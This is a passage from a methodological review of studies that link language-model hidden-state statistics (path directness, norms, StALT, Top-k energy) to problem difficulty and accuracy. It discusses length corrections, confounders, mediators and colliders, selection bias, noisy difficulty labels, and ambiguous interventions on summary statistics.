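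Gjølbye and colleagues overstate the result for mathematics when they describe the reversal as common to all three types of problem. A rank correlation over 500 problems has a standard error of about 0.045, so a correlation of +0.05 in a single model would be compatible with no relation, and the median for the baselines stayed negative. On satisfiability puzzles, the corrected correlation is clearly positive but nearly the same in reasoning models and baselines, so training for reasoning does not explain it. Programming is the only domain with a large difference between the two groups. All six reasoning models had positive corrected correlations there, including two that were trained for reasoning in different ways from the same baseline, whose correlation was near zero.

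These correlations are between directness and difficulty, so they concern the first link in the chain from difficulty through the statistic to accuracy. They do not show that a less direct path makes an answer wrong. On programming problems, the correlation is much weaker among incorrect responses than among correct ones.

The researchers collected 30 responses to each programming problem from one model, and differences between problems accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in directness. The model's corrected correlation was +0.51 with all 30 responses and averaged +0.44 with random samples of five, so five responses per problem give a reasonably stable estimate.

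The comparison with the baselines also depends on how the end of the solution is identified. Most reasoning models mark the end of their reasoning, but the researchers had to infer it for the baselines from signs such as the first block of code. Changing this rule shifted the correlations by 0.009 on average for reasoning models and by 0.090 for baselines, with a maximum of 0.221. These shifts are too small to explain the gap on programming problems but could matter in mathematics.

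Statistics that count dimensions also depend on response length. PCA90 is the smallest number of directions that together account for 90 per cent of the variance in a response's hidden states. A response with 11 sampled states can vary in at most 10 directions, and one with 101 states in at most 100. If the states were random, PCA90 would be about 9 for the shorter response and about 90 for the longer one. In reasoning models, correcting for length reduced the median correlation between PCA90 and difficulty from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming problems and from +0.58 to zero on satisfiability puzzles.

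Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) report that harder tasks produce hidden-state paths with a greater effective dimension. They use a different measure from PCA90, but the PCA90 results show how much of such a relation can come from longer responses.

### The shape of the correction

Directness falls nonlinearly as responses get longer, and a regression removes the effect of length only if it assumes the right curve. In the invented example below, difficulty and response length both increase steadily across six problems. Directness is exactly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of generated tokens, so difficulty affects it only through length.

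| Difficulty rank | Tokens | Directness | Remainder after the log-length fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | +0.010 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.032 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.013 | +0.004 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.010 | +0.011 |

The rank correlation between difficulty and directness is −1 before the log-length correction and +0.43 after it. The sign reverses only because the correction fits a straight line in log *N* to a curved relation. A correction based on $1/\sqrt{N}$ would leave no residual.

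Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to their main correction:

- An inverse-square-root version predicts directness from $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the random walk suggests.
- A log-log version predicts the logarithm of directness from log *N*. It fits any relation in which directness is proportional to a power of length, including both $1/\sqrt{N}$ and 1/*N*.
- A binned version compares only problems with responses of similar length, so it needs no formula for the curve.

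Rank correlations measured how well the results of each alternative agreed with those of the main correction. The table also includes curvature variability, which measures how unevenly the path bends from one point to the next.

| Alternative correction | Agreement for directness | Agreement for curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Log-log | −0.003 | 0.95 |
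| Binned | −0.62 | 0.50 |

The agreement of 0.96 for directness is weaker support than it appears, because the two formulas have nearly the same shape over much of the relevant range. For responses spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, log *N* and $1/\sqrt{N}$ correlate at −0.99. If directness fell as 1/*N*, both corrections would leave a similar curved remainder. The log-log version would remove that relation completely, and it is one of the two versions that do not agree with the main result.

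The researchers write that the gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming problems remains under all four corrections, although its size varies. This is hard to reconcile with an agreement of −0.62 if that figure covers all eleven models on those problems. Two corrections that both rank every reasoning model above every baseline must have an agreement of at least 0.50, even if one reverses the other's order within each group.

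One check supports the main correction. On programming problems, the remainders for directness had little rank correlation with length, whereas in the invented example that correlation is +0.43. The simple artefact in the example is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the reversal from −0.73 to +0.41 depends on the assumed form of the correction. The raw correlation of −0.73 is no more reliable, because it includes the full effect of length.

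For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between curvature variability and difficulty was negative under all four length corrections, but its size varied. The values were −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and, with binning, −0.02. Binning can weaken a real relation, because problems with similar response lengths also tend to have similar difficulty. But under the main correction, which gave −0.50, curvature variability still correlated moderately with length, so part of that value may be due to length.

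Measuring directness over a fixed number of tokens, such as the first 500 of every response, would avoid the choice of a curve, because every path would have the same number of steps. Using a fixed share of each response would not make the paths equally long. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the relation on programming problems was already present in the first 10 per cent of the response, but 10 per cent of a longer response is still a longer path. However, a fixed number of tokens may cover only the opening of one response and nearly the whole of another.

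None of these methods shows whether the effect of length should be removed at all, since length may be part of how difficulty affects accuracy.

### The summed norm as an answer-selection score

Selecting the best of several responses to one problem rules out difficulty as an explanation, but the responses can still differ in length. *The Tell-Tale Norm* proposes to choose the response with the highest value of

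$$S = \sum_{t}\ \sum_{\ell=L/3}^{L} \|h_t^{(\ell)}\|,$$

where *t* runs over all generated tokens and $\ell$ over the middle and late layers. The idea is that larger norms indicate more intense reasoning. But the formula adds a positive number for every token, so it also rewards length. Suppose one response has 2,000 tokens with an average norm of 60 per layer, and another has 8,000 tokens with an average of 50. The first has the higher norm per token, but the second has the higher score by a factor of 3.3.

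The method did better than a random choice. On MMLU-Pro, selection by norm raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from an average of 67.9 per cent over eight runs to 71.4 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 66.7 per cent, a difference of two problems out of 30. The paper also compares the method with two versions of DeepConf, which uses the model's confidence in its tokens. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare it with choosing the longest or the shortest response.

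The paper also describes the score in three different ways. The formula in the main text adds up all norms. One appendix adds up only unusually high norms, or peaks, in the last third of the response and the deepest quarter of the layers. Another appendix gives the default as the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens, which would remove the direct reward for length. It compares this default with three variants on Qwen3-4B:

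| Selection score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (average accuracy) | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Default | 66.7 | 60.0 | 50.2 | 71.4 |
| Number of peaks | 70.0 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 70.2 |
| Sum of norms | 66.7 | 62.5 | 52.2 | 72.1 |
| Default, middle layers only | 61.7 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 68.4 |

These results are some evidence that length is not the whole explanation. If the default score is the count per token, it succeeds without directly rewarding length. If it is the sum of norms and depends only on length, it should select nearly the same responses whichever layers are included. But restricting it to the middle layers removed most of the gain.

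Choosing the longest response would be a more direct test and would need no new responses. If this also reached about 71 per cent on MMLU-Pro, the norms would add little to a count of tokens. If it did no better than choosing at random, length could not explain the gain. It might even do worse, since incorrect responses tend to be longer. Choosing the response with the highest average norm per token would show whether norms help when the score does not rise directly with the number of tokens. Length could still affect that choice indirectly, so a stricter test would choose only among responses of similar length.

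Response length also complicates the paper's comparison of benchmarks. In Qwen3-8B, the total norm per response was much higher on AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on easier benchmarks. The main text links this to more intense reasoning, but an appendix attributes it to longer responses, which add more tokens to the sum. The appendix reports that the total is two to three times as high on AIME and GPQA as on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and GSM-Plus. If the responses are longer by the same factor, the average norm per token is about the same.

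The ratio of the last-layer norm to the first-layer norm, which is not a sum over tokens, was also highest on AIME and GPQA. It therefore better supports a relation between norm and difficulty, although the benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format. The benchmarks ranked differently on other measures. The average size of norm peaks was largest on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, the easier mathematics benchmarks, so a larger norm does not consistently indicate a harder problem.

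### StALT compared with response length

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, avoided the growth of a sum by averaging over tokens. Their statistic, StALT, measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_t^{(\ell)}\,\|h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{t-1}^{(\ell)}\|.$$

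The weights $w_t^{(\ell)}$ sum to one for each token and are largest for the layers that change the hidden state most. In practice, nearly all the weight falls on a single layer. Using only the layer with the largest change altered the AUROC by at most 0.0003 in ten tests.

They tested how well StALT predicts correctness for seven models on five question sets and compared it with response length, treating shorter responses as more likely to be correct. The table shows the average AUROC for three groups of models: three Qwen3 models, two other reasoning models (SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b), and two models without reasoning training.

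| Questions | Qwen3: length | Qwen3: StALT | Other reasoning models: length | Other reasoning models: StALT | Non-reasoning models: length | Non-reasoning models: StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
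| MMLU-Pro, most other subjects | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

For the Qwen3 models, StALT had a higher AUROC than the token count in nine of the 15 comparisons, tied in four and was lower in two, with an average advantage of only 0.015. For the other two reasoning models, the token count had the higher AUROC in all ten comparisons, by 0.09 on average. The researchers first noticed the pattern behind StALT in a small Qwen3 model, so the results for other families are a better test of whether it generalizes, and they do not support using StALT in place of a token count.

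Two predictors with similar AUROCs can contain different information, so StALT might be useful in addition to length. Furuya and Tanimura tested this by grouping Qwen3-4B's responses to MATH-500 by length and calculating the AUROC within each group. StALT still predicted correctness, which is evidence that it contains information beyond length. But they did this for only one model and one benchmark, and they described the length groups as coarse. In a group that ran from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, for example, one response could be twice as long as another.

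Fitting a regression that predicts correctness from exact length, then adding StALT, would show how much StALT improves predictions on held-out problems. The regression would still need to control for difficulty, because the reported AUROCs mostly compare answers to different problems. Furuya and Tanimura ran each model five times on every benchmark, so their data could also show whether StALT separates correct from incorrect responses of similar length to the same problem.

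Researchers can also test the effect of length directly by extending a response without meaningfully changing its content. *U-Space* did this for measures of uncertainty by keeping the question and final answer fixed and lengthening the reasoning between them without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Some measures rose and others fell as the reasoning grew, which the study attributes to differences in how they combine values across tokens. The same test could show how much StALT, directness or a summed norm changes with length when the problem and answer stay the same.

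## Choosing what to control for

Whether a study should control for a variable such as response length, difficulty or output confidence depends on that variable's causes and effects. Controlling for the right variables removes a misleading correlation between an activation statistic and accuracy, but controlling for the wrong ones can hide a real effect or create a false one.

### Matching, regression and partial correlation

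Matching compares attempts that have the same value of a control variable. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones. The hidden states are dense in 800 of the easy attempts and 200 of the hard ones, and sparse in the rest. The model solves 90 per cent of the easy problems and 40 per cent of the hard ones, whether its states are dense or sparse. Overall accuracy is then 80 per cent with dense states and 50 per cent with sparse states, even though accuracy at each level of difficulty is the same for both.

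To obtain one adjusted figure, a researcher averages the accuracies at each level, weighted by the level's share of all attempts:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_z P(\text{correct} \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(Z=z),$$

where *S* is the statistic and *Z* the control variable. Here the result is 65 per cent for both kinds of state. Within-problem comparison is the strictest form of matching on difficulty, because the control variable is the problem itself.

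Regression replaces the groups with a fitted equation, such as accuracy = *a* + *bS* + *cZ*. If all variables have a variance of one, the coefficient of the statistic is

$$b = \frac{r_{SA} - r_{SZ}\,r_{AZ}}{1 - r_{SZ}^2},$$

where *A* is accuracy. A partial correlation has the same numerator and a different denominator, so it always has the same sign as *b*.

These formulas contain no information about the direction of causation, so a regression program returns a number whether or not the control makes sense. According to Cinelli and colleagues, a good set of controls must block every non-causal path between the statistic and accuracy, leave the causal paths open, and open no new non-causal path.

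### Bad controls that precede the answer

A common rule is to control for everything that is fixed before the supposed cause occurs. Cinelli and colleagues describe two structures in which this rule fails.

The first is called M-bias. Suppose a wordy writing style lengthens prompts and raises the statistic, while extra conditions in a problem lengthen prompts and lower accuracy. Prompt length affects neither the statistic nor accuracy, and the statistic and accuracy are unrelated. But among prompts of equal length, the wordier ones tend to contain fewer conditions, so a higher statistic goes with higher accuracy. If a change of one standard deviation in each cause changes its effect by 0.6 standard deviations, controlling for prompt length changes the statistic's coefficient from 0 to +0.15.

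If prompt length also affects accuracy directly, the estimate is biased with or without the control. Which estimate is more biased depends on the strengths of the effects, which the researcher usually does not know.

The second structure is bias amplification. Suppose answer format has an effect of 0.8 on the statistic and none on accuracy, while unmeasured difficulty has an effect of 0.5 on the statistic and −0.5 on accuracy. Without any control, the coefficient of the statistic is −0.25, purely because of difficulty. Controlling for format changes it to −0.25/(1 − 0.8²) = −0.69. The control removes variation in the statistic that is unrelated to accuracy, so difficulty accounts for a larger share of what remains. If format also affects accuracy, there is good reason to control for it, but doing so makes it more important to deal with difficulty.

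### Three roles of response length

Response length can be a confounder, a mediator or a collider. In the table, every arrow has a strength of 0.6, and the arrows into accuracy are negative.

| Role of length | Causal arrows | True effect of the statistic | Coefficient without control | Coefficient after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Length → statistic, length → accuracy | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
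| Mediator | Statistic → length → accuracy | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Collider | Statistic → length ← difficulty → accuracy | 0 | 0 | +0.34 |

Response length is a confounder if longer responses mechanically change the statistic, as they do with directness, and also leave more room for mistakes. In that case, controlling for it is correct.

Length is a mediator if a hidden state early in the response makes the model reason for longer, and the longer reasoning changes the answer. Controlling for length would then remove the effect the study is looking for. The first two rows of the table have the same correlations, so no regression on these three variables can distinguish a confounder from a mediator.

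Controlling for even a proxy for length can hide part of the effect. Suppose length is a mediator and a researcher controls for the number of paragraphs, which correlates with length at 0.8. The coefficient shrinks from −0.36 to −0.17.

In the last row, the statistic lengthens responses but has no effect on accuracy. Hard problems also get longer responses. Among responses of the same length, those with a high statistic tend to answer easier problems, because the statistic already accounts for some of their length. A high statistic therefore seems to improve accuracy.

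Cinelli and colleagues point to a medical puzzle that may have the same structure. Babies of mothers who smoked had a higher death rate overall, but a lower one among babies with low birth weight. If the mother didn't smoke, something else caused the low birth weight, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

When a statistic is measured rules out some of these roles. The hidden state at the last prompt token is computed before the response, so response length cannot affect it and cannot be a confounder. Controlling for length is then a mistake if the aim is to estimate the total effect of that state. If a statistic is averaged over the whole response, length can play all three roles at once. One remedy is to measure the statistic over a fixed early stretch of the response.

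The right control also depends on the effect of interest. Gjølbye and colleagues studied how difficulty relates to directness. Length is a mediator in that relation, because harder problems produce longer responses and longer responses are less direct. Their length correction therefore addresses the part of the relation that does not run through length. Interpreting the result as a direct effect also requires assuming that nothing else affects both length and directness. Repetition could violate this assumption, since it can lengthen a response and make its path less direct.

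### Truncated, unreadable and correct-only responses

Dropping responses from a dataset has much the same effect as controlling for the criterion used to drop them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, 250 for each combination of easy or hard problem and dense or sparse state. With unlimited tokens, it would solve 90 per cent of the easy problems and 50 per cent of the hard ones in either state. Sparse states make responses to hard problems longer, and 80 per cent of those longer responses hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

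| Treatment of truncated responses | Accuracy with dense states | Accuracy with sparse states |
|---|---|---|
| Limit raised until none are truncated | 70% | 70% |
| Counted as wrong | 70% | 50% |
| Dropped | 70% | 83% |

Counting truncated responses as wrong gives the true accuracy under this token limit, and sparse states lower that accuracy. Dropping truncated responses makes sparse states look beneficial, because it removes most of the hard problems from the sparse group. Dropping answers that a grading program cannot read causes the same kind of bias if both the statistic and difficulty affect how often such answers occur.

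Studies can guard against this by reporting how many responses they lost at each level of difficulty and by repeating the analysis with the lost responses included. Gjølbye and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens and report few truncated responses, and removing those did not change the overall contrast between reasoning models and baselines. On logic puzzles, they counted a response without a recognizable verdict as incorrect. This avoids selection, but some of the measured errors may be formatting failures.

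Analysing only correct answers can create a correlation between difficulty and the statistic. Suppose half of all hidden states are favourable, on easy and hard problems alike. On easy problems, accuracy is 95 per cent with a favourable state and 85 per cent without one. On hard problems, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. Among correct answers, the share of favourable states is 95/180, or 53 per cent, on easy problems and 60/80, or 75 per cent, on hard ones. A researcher might wrongly conclude that difficulty affects the model's hidden state.

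After the length correction, harder programming problems go with more direct paths mainly among correct responses. This finding is harder to interpret because, if directness or something related to it affects success, splitting the responses by correctness could by itself make the two groups differ. Gjølbye and colleagues treat the separate results for correct and incorrect responses as a supplement to those for all responses.

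Selecting on correctness does less harm when the question is only whether the statistic and accuracy are related. Afzal and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems. Such selection changes the estimated size of an effect, a distortion that Cinelli and colleagues call case-control bias. But if the statistic has no effect on accuracy and shares no causes with it, selecting on accuracy cannot create a correlation between them.

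### Errors in the measure of difficulty

A study can choose the right control and still fail to remove confounding because it measures that control badly. Suppose true difficulty correlates at 0.8 with the statistic and at −0.8 with accuracy, and nothing else connects the statistic to accuracy. The statistic and accuracy then correlate at 0.8 × −0.8 = −0.64.

The researcher has only a difficulty label that correlates at 0.65 with true difficulty. If the errors in the label are unrelated to everything else, it correlates at 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 with the statistic and at −0.52 with accuracy. The partial correlation is

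$$r_{SA \cdot \text{label}} = \frac{-0.64 - (0.52)(-0.52)}{1 - 0.52^2} = \frac{-0.3696}{0.7296} = -0.51.$$

About four fifths of the false correlation remains. With 500 problems, the 95% interval for the remaining correlation would run from −0.57 to −0.44, so the researcher could easily report a strong relation that "remains after controlling for difficulty". Using more problems would narrow the interval, but it would still center on the wrong value.

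| Correlation of the label with true difficulty | Correlation left between statistic and accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.64 |
| 0.42 | −0.59 |
| 0.65 | −0.51 |
| 0.90 | −0.25 |
| 0.97 | −0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Commonly used labels may be nearer the top of this table than the bottom. Gjølbye and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between the five levels of the MATH benchmark and a difficulty scale they fitted to results from 32 models. If the fitted scale were exact, controlling for MATH levels in the example would weaken the correlation only slightly, from −0.64 to −0.59.

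The fitted scale is not exact, so 0.42 is not the accuracy of the MATH levels. Leaving out any one of the 32 models hardly changes the scale's ranking of the mathematics problems, but the scale describes how hard the problems are for these models as a group. In a study of one model, the confounder is how hard the problems are for that model.

Combining several difficulty labels helps if their errors are independent. The average of five labels that each correlate at 0.65 with true difficulty would correlate with it at 0.89, and controlling for that average would leave a correlation of −0.28. For a particular model, the share of correct answers over many separate attempts is a more direct measure of difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same problem requires no measure of difficulty.

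### Output confidence

A model's confidence in its next token predicts errors and is usually available without extra computation. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested how much a linear probe of the middle layers adds to confidence as a predictor. The outcome was the loss on each token of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is high when the model predicted badly. Confidence was the probability of the model's most likely token.

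In the smallest version of GPT-2, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with loss. After Carmichael controlled for confidence and the norm of the hidden state, the correlation fell 44 per cent, to 0.289. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent.

Part of this overlap is arithmetic, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence when the most likely token is the correct one. The link between confidence and the correctness of a long mathematical answer is less direct, so the percentages may not hold for benchmark accuracy.

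The remaining correlation was not just noise, since probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to zero. When Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small neural network trained on GPT-2's last layer, a correlation of 0.14 remained, so the middle layers contained some information that this network did not recover from the last layer. The correlation after controlling for confidence and norm varied widely between models of similar size. It was 0.263 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.091 in Llama-3.2-3B.

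Statistics with a fixed formula did much worse than the trained probe. In GPT-2, the norm, the sum of squared activations, the share of active coordinates and the entropy of the activations all had correlations between −0.11 and 0 after the controls. The norm's correlation had to be near zero because the norm was itself one of the controls, and the sum of squares measures nearly the same thing. The results for the share of active coordinates and entropy are more informative. Entropy, which is closely related to effective rank, kept the strongest correlation of the four, at −0.11.

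For prediction, a new signal has to improve on confidence. Carmichael used the probe and confidence separately to flag 10 per cent of tokens each in GPT-2, and counted a loss above the median as an error. Errors flagged only by the probe made up 10.8 per cent of all errors. Random flagging in place of the probe would have given 8.1 per cent, so the practical gain was 2.7 percentage points.

For a causal claim, the fall from 0.514 to 0.289 is ambiguous. Confidence in a token cannot be a common cause of the token's loss and its middle-layer hidden state, because the model computes confidence later, from the last hidden state. At least two causal structures remain:

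- An unpredictable passage affects the middle layers and separately makes the model less certain. The probe and confidence then both measure the unpredictability of the text, and the hidden-state feature that the probe detects need not affect the prediction.
- The feature in the middle layers itself makes the next-token distribution flatter or moves probability to the wrong token. Confidence is then a product of the mechanism, and controlling for it removes part of a real effect.

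In the second structure, controlling for confidence is like controlling for the number of paragraphs when length is the mediator. A statistic could therefore still be a cause of errors even if its correlation with accuracy disappears after controlling for confidence. If the correlation remains, the statistic could still be a by-product, because confidence is an imperfect measure of the model's uncertainty, just as a label is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

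Confidence can also be a confounder over a whole response. An uncertain model is more likely to sample an unusual token. That token changes the text that follows, which affects both the later hidden states and the final answer. A study that measures its statistic late in the response may need to control for confidence in the earlier tokens, but not for confidence in the final answer.

Carmichael makes no claim that the model uses the information found by the probe. The study measures only what a linear readout can extract.

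### Encoding and decoding results

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they relate brain activity to what a person sees or does. An encoding analysis predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a decoding analysis predicts the condition from brain activity. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions each result allows.

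A feature is relevant for encoding if it varies with the condition on its own. It is relevant for decoding if leaving it out makes the prediction worse even when all the other features are available. The rules also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus the experimenter assigns at random or a response that follows the brain activity. For language models, a randomly assigned change to a prompt is a stimulus, and the correctness of the answer is a response.

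| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Condition is a random stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
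| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Decoding results are hard to interpret because a decoder can use a feature that is unrelated to the condition. Suppose the condition is difficulty, and one coordinate of a hidden state equals difficulty plus background variation, while a second coordinate equals the background alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers difficulty exactly. A probe will therefore give the second coordinate a large weight, although difficulty has no effect on it. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides context.

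Researchers can learn more by combining the two analyses. Weichwald and colleagues recorded the brain activity of volunteers instructed either to rest or to plan an arm movement. The strength of the brain rhythm changed with the instruction in all six sources they examined, but only two, in the visual and movement areas, were relevant for decoding the instruction. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly.

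These rules support the claim that adding answer options raises a language model's Top-k energy, because the experimenters added the options themselves and kept the questions the same. The rules don't support the same causal claim about the difficulty levels of MATH-500, because nobody assigned those levels at random and problems at different levels also differ in topic and length.

A correlation between an activation statistic and correctness does not establish causation, and neither does a probe that successfully predicts correctness. If a statistic correlates with correctness but does not improve a prediction that already uses other features, it is not a direct cause relative to those features, though it may still affect correctness through them.

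The firmest conclusion about correctness is that a statistic unrelated to it is not a cause of it. Even this requires enough data to treat a missing correlation as independence, and a test that can detect nonlinear relations as well as linear ones. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that no effects cancel exactly. A hidden state that makes a model more prone to errors but also makes it reason for longer could violate this assumption. If the extra reasoning corrected as many errors as the state caused, the state would be unrelated to accuracy despite affecting it in two ways.

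## Why a summary statistic is hard to change on its own

The last hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, and its norm and Top-k energy are properties of that state. An experimenter can change either statistic only by changing some of the state's coordinates. The effect on the answer depends on which coordinates change, so the same change in a statistic can affect the answer in different ways.

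### Ambiguous interventions

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example in which HDL cholesterol protects against heart disease and LDL cholesterol causes it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one of the two is high and the other is low. The risk of heart disease is 10 per cent with high HDL and low LDL, but 80 per cent with low HDL and high LDL.

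The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore ambiguous, because two interventions with very different effects both satisfy it. The risk in the whole population is 48 per cent, so one drug could lower it and another could raise it, even though both bring total cholesterol to the same level. A randomized trial of either drug would give a clear result, but no one could tell from the data that the result depended on the choice of drug.

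The same thing can happen in a toy language model whose hidden state has four coordinates and which chooses between two possible next tokens, one right and one wrong. Suppose the model divides the hidden state by its root mean square, and the right token's score then exceeds the wrong token's by the sum of the last three coordinates.

| Hidden state | Top-25% energy | Probability of the right token |
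|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 2, 1), the original | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| (6, −2, 2, 1) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| (4, −2, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| (4, 0, 2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Raising the energy from 0.64 to 0.80 can barely matter, do serious harm or help. The expression $P(\text{correct} \mid do(S = s))$ has a definite value only after someone specifies how often to use each hidden state *h* that has the value *s*:

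$$P(\text{correct} \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_h P(\text{correct} \mid do(h))\,q(h \mid s),$$

where *q* contains these frequencies. In the cholesterol example, 27 per cent of the people with medium total cholesterol have high HDL and the other 73 per cent have high LDL. With these frequencies the risk is 61 per cent, which is also what an observational study would find. Neither drug would produce that figure.

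In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward proposes a test for when a summary variable can stand in for its details. Once an intervention fixes the summary, changing the details without changing the summary should not affect the outcome. In the second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, total cholesterol passes this test for heart disease, because the risk at medium total cholesterol is 30 per cent whichever type is high. In the same version, it fails for another disease, whose risk is 90 per cent with high HDL and 20 per cent with low HDL. An activation statistic could likewise be an adequate summary for predicting an intervention's effect on response length but not its effect on accuracy.

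A strict version of the test rules out all the single-vector statistics discussed so far. Reversing the sign of every coordinate leaves the norm, the Top-k energy and the coordinate-based effective rank unchanged. But in a model without bias terms in its output step, it reverses the sign of every token's score, so the most likely token becomes the least likely.

A defender of the sparsity claim can reply that models don't produce such reversed states, so the test should cover only states that occur in practice. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* supports a tolerant standard of this kind. Coarse variables are easier to measure and simplify causal models, so some ambiguity can be worth accepting. But to show that the ambiguity is small enough, researchers would have to produce the same change in sparsity in several realistic ways and find similar changes in accuracy.

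Statistical adjustment cannot resolve the ambiguity. Dong points out that when one component of a total is held fixed, changing the total means changing the other component. For example, changing total cholesterol with HDL fixed means changing LDL. Similarly, an experiment that raises Top-k energy while holding the largest coordinates fixed measures the effect of shrinking the small ones.

### Fat-handed interventions

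In the standard definition, an intervention on a variable may affect the outcome only through that variable. A fat-handed intervention also affects the outcome by another route, as when a low-cholesterol diet also cuts salt. This problem is separate from ambiguity, because the diet would be fat-handed even if there were only one kind of cholesterol.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that some variables allow only fat-handed interventions. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The movement consists of changes in the plant's cells, so nothing can cause it without also affecting the cells. Top-k energy depends on the coordinates in the same way, so no intervention can change it without changing at least one coordinate, although many interventions change the coordinates without changing the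 energy.

If sparsity could not be a cause because changing it also changes individual activations, nearly every summary variable in science would be ruled out too. Woodward argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that such objections rely on holding the wrong things fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he argues that an intervention on a summary variable should include the matching change in the underlying details, and that these details are not confounders. Room temperature shows why this is reasonable. Heating a room always changes the motion of its molecules, but a thermometer gives the same reading for practically every pattern of motion with the same temperature.

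The reply removes the general objection to summary variables, but sparsity still has to pass the same test as temperature. Baumgartner and Gebharter also identify a drawback of accepting fat-handed interventions. If an intervention always changes both the whole and its parts, the fact that they change together is not evidence of a further connection between them. Similarly, if accuracy falls after an experimenter makes a hidden state sparser, the cause could be the sparsity or the loss of whatever information the altered coordinates contained.

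### Rescaling the last hidden state

The norm of the last hidden state is a case in which the ambiguity has a simple solution. Every vector has a length and a direction, and an experimenter can change the length alone by multiplying all coordinates by the same positive number *c*. Many current models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, normalize the last hidden state by its root mean square (RMS):

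$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a learned weight for each coordinate. Replacing *h* with *ch* multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by *c*, which is why rescaling leaves the next-token scores practically unchanged. Later tokens are also unaffected, because their attention updates use the states that enter each layer, and no layer follows the last one.

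Changing the norm at this point therefore has no effect on the token if the direction stays fixed. For example, replacing (3, 0, 0, 0) with either (5, 0, 0, 0) or (3, 4, 0, 0) raises the norm from 3 to 5, but only the second replacement changes the direction and therefore the scores.

This result is limited because some software returns the last hidden state after normalization, and multiplying that vector by *c* multiplies every score by *c*. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more concentrated if *c* is above 1 and more even if it is below 1, so sampled answers can change.

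The result also doesn't extend to earlier layers, where lengthening the vector makes later updates change its direction less. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 3). The sum is (3, 3), at 45 degrees to the first axis. If an experimenter doubles the hidden state first, the layer still adds (0, 3) because it normalizes its input, and the sum is (6, 3), at 27 degrees.

Rescaling is no test of Top-k energy, because it leaves that statistic unchanged.

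### Rotating a whole model

Top-k energy depends on the choice of axes, which engineers can change without changing the model's answers. For example, if a hidden state is (3, 0, 0, 0) and a token's row in the output matrix is (1, 0, 0, 0), the token's score is 3. Rotating both vectors can turn the hidden state into (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and the row into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The score and the hidden state's norm are still 3, but the share of energy in the top quarter of the coordinates falls from 1 to 0.25.

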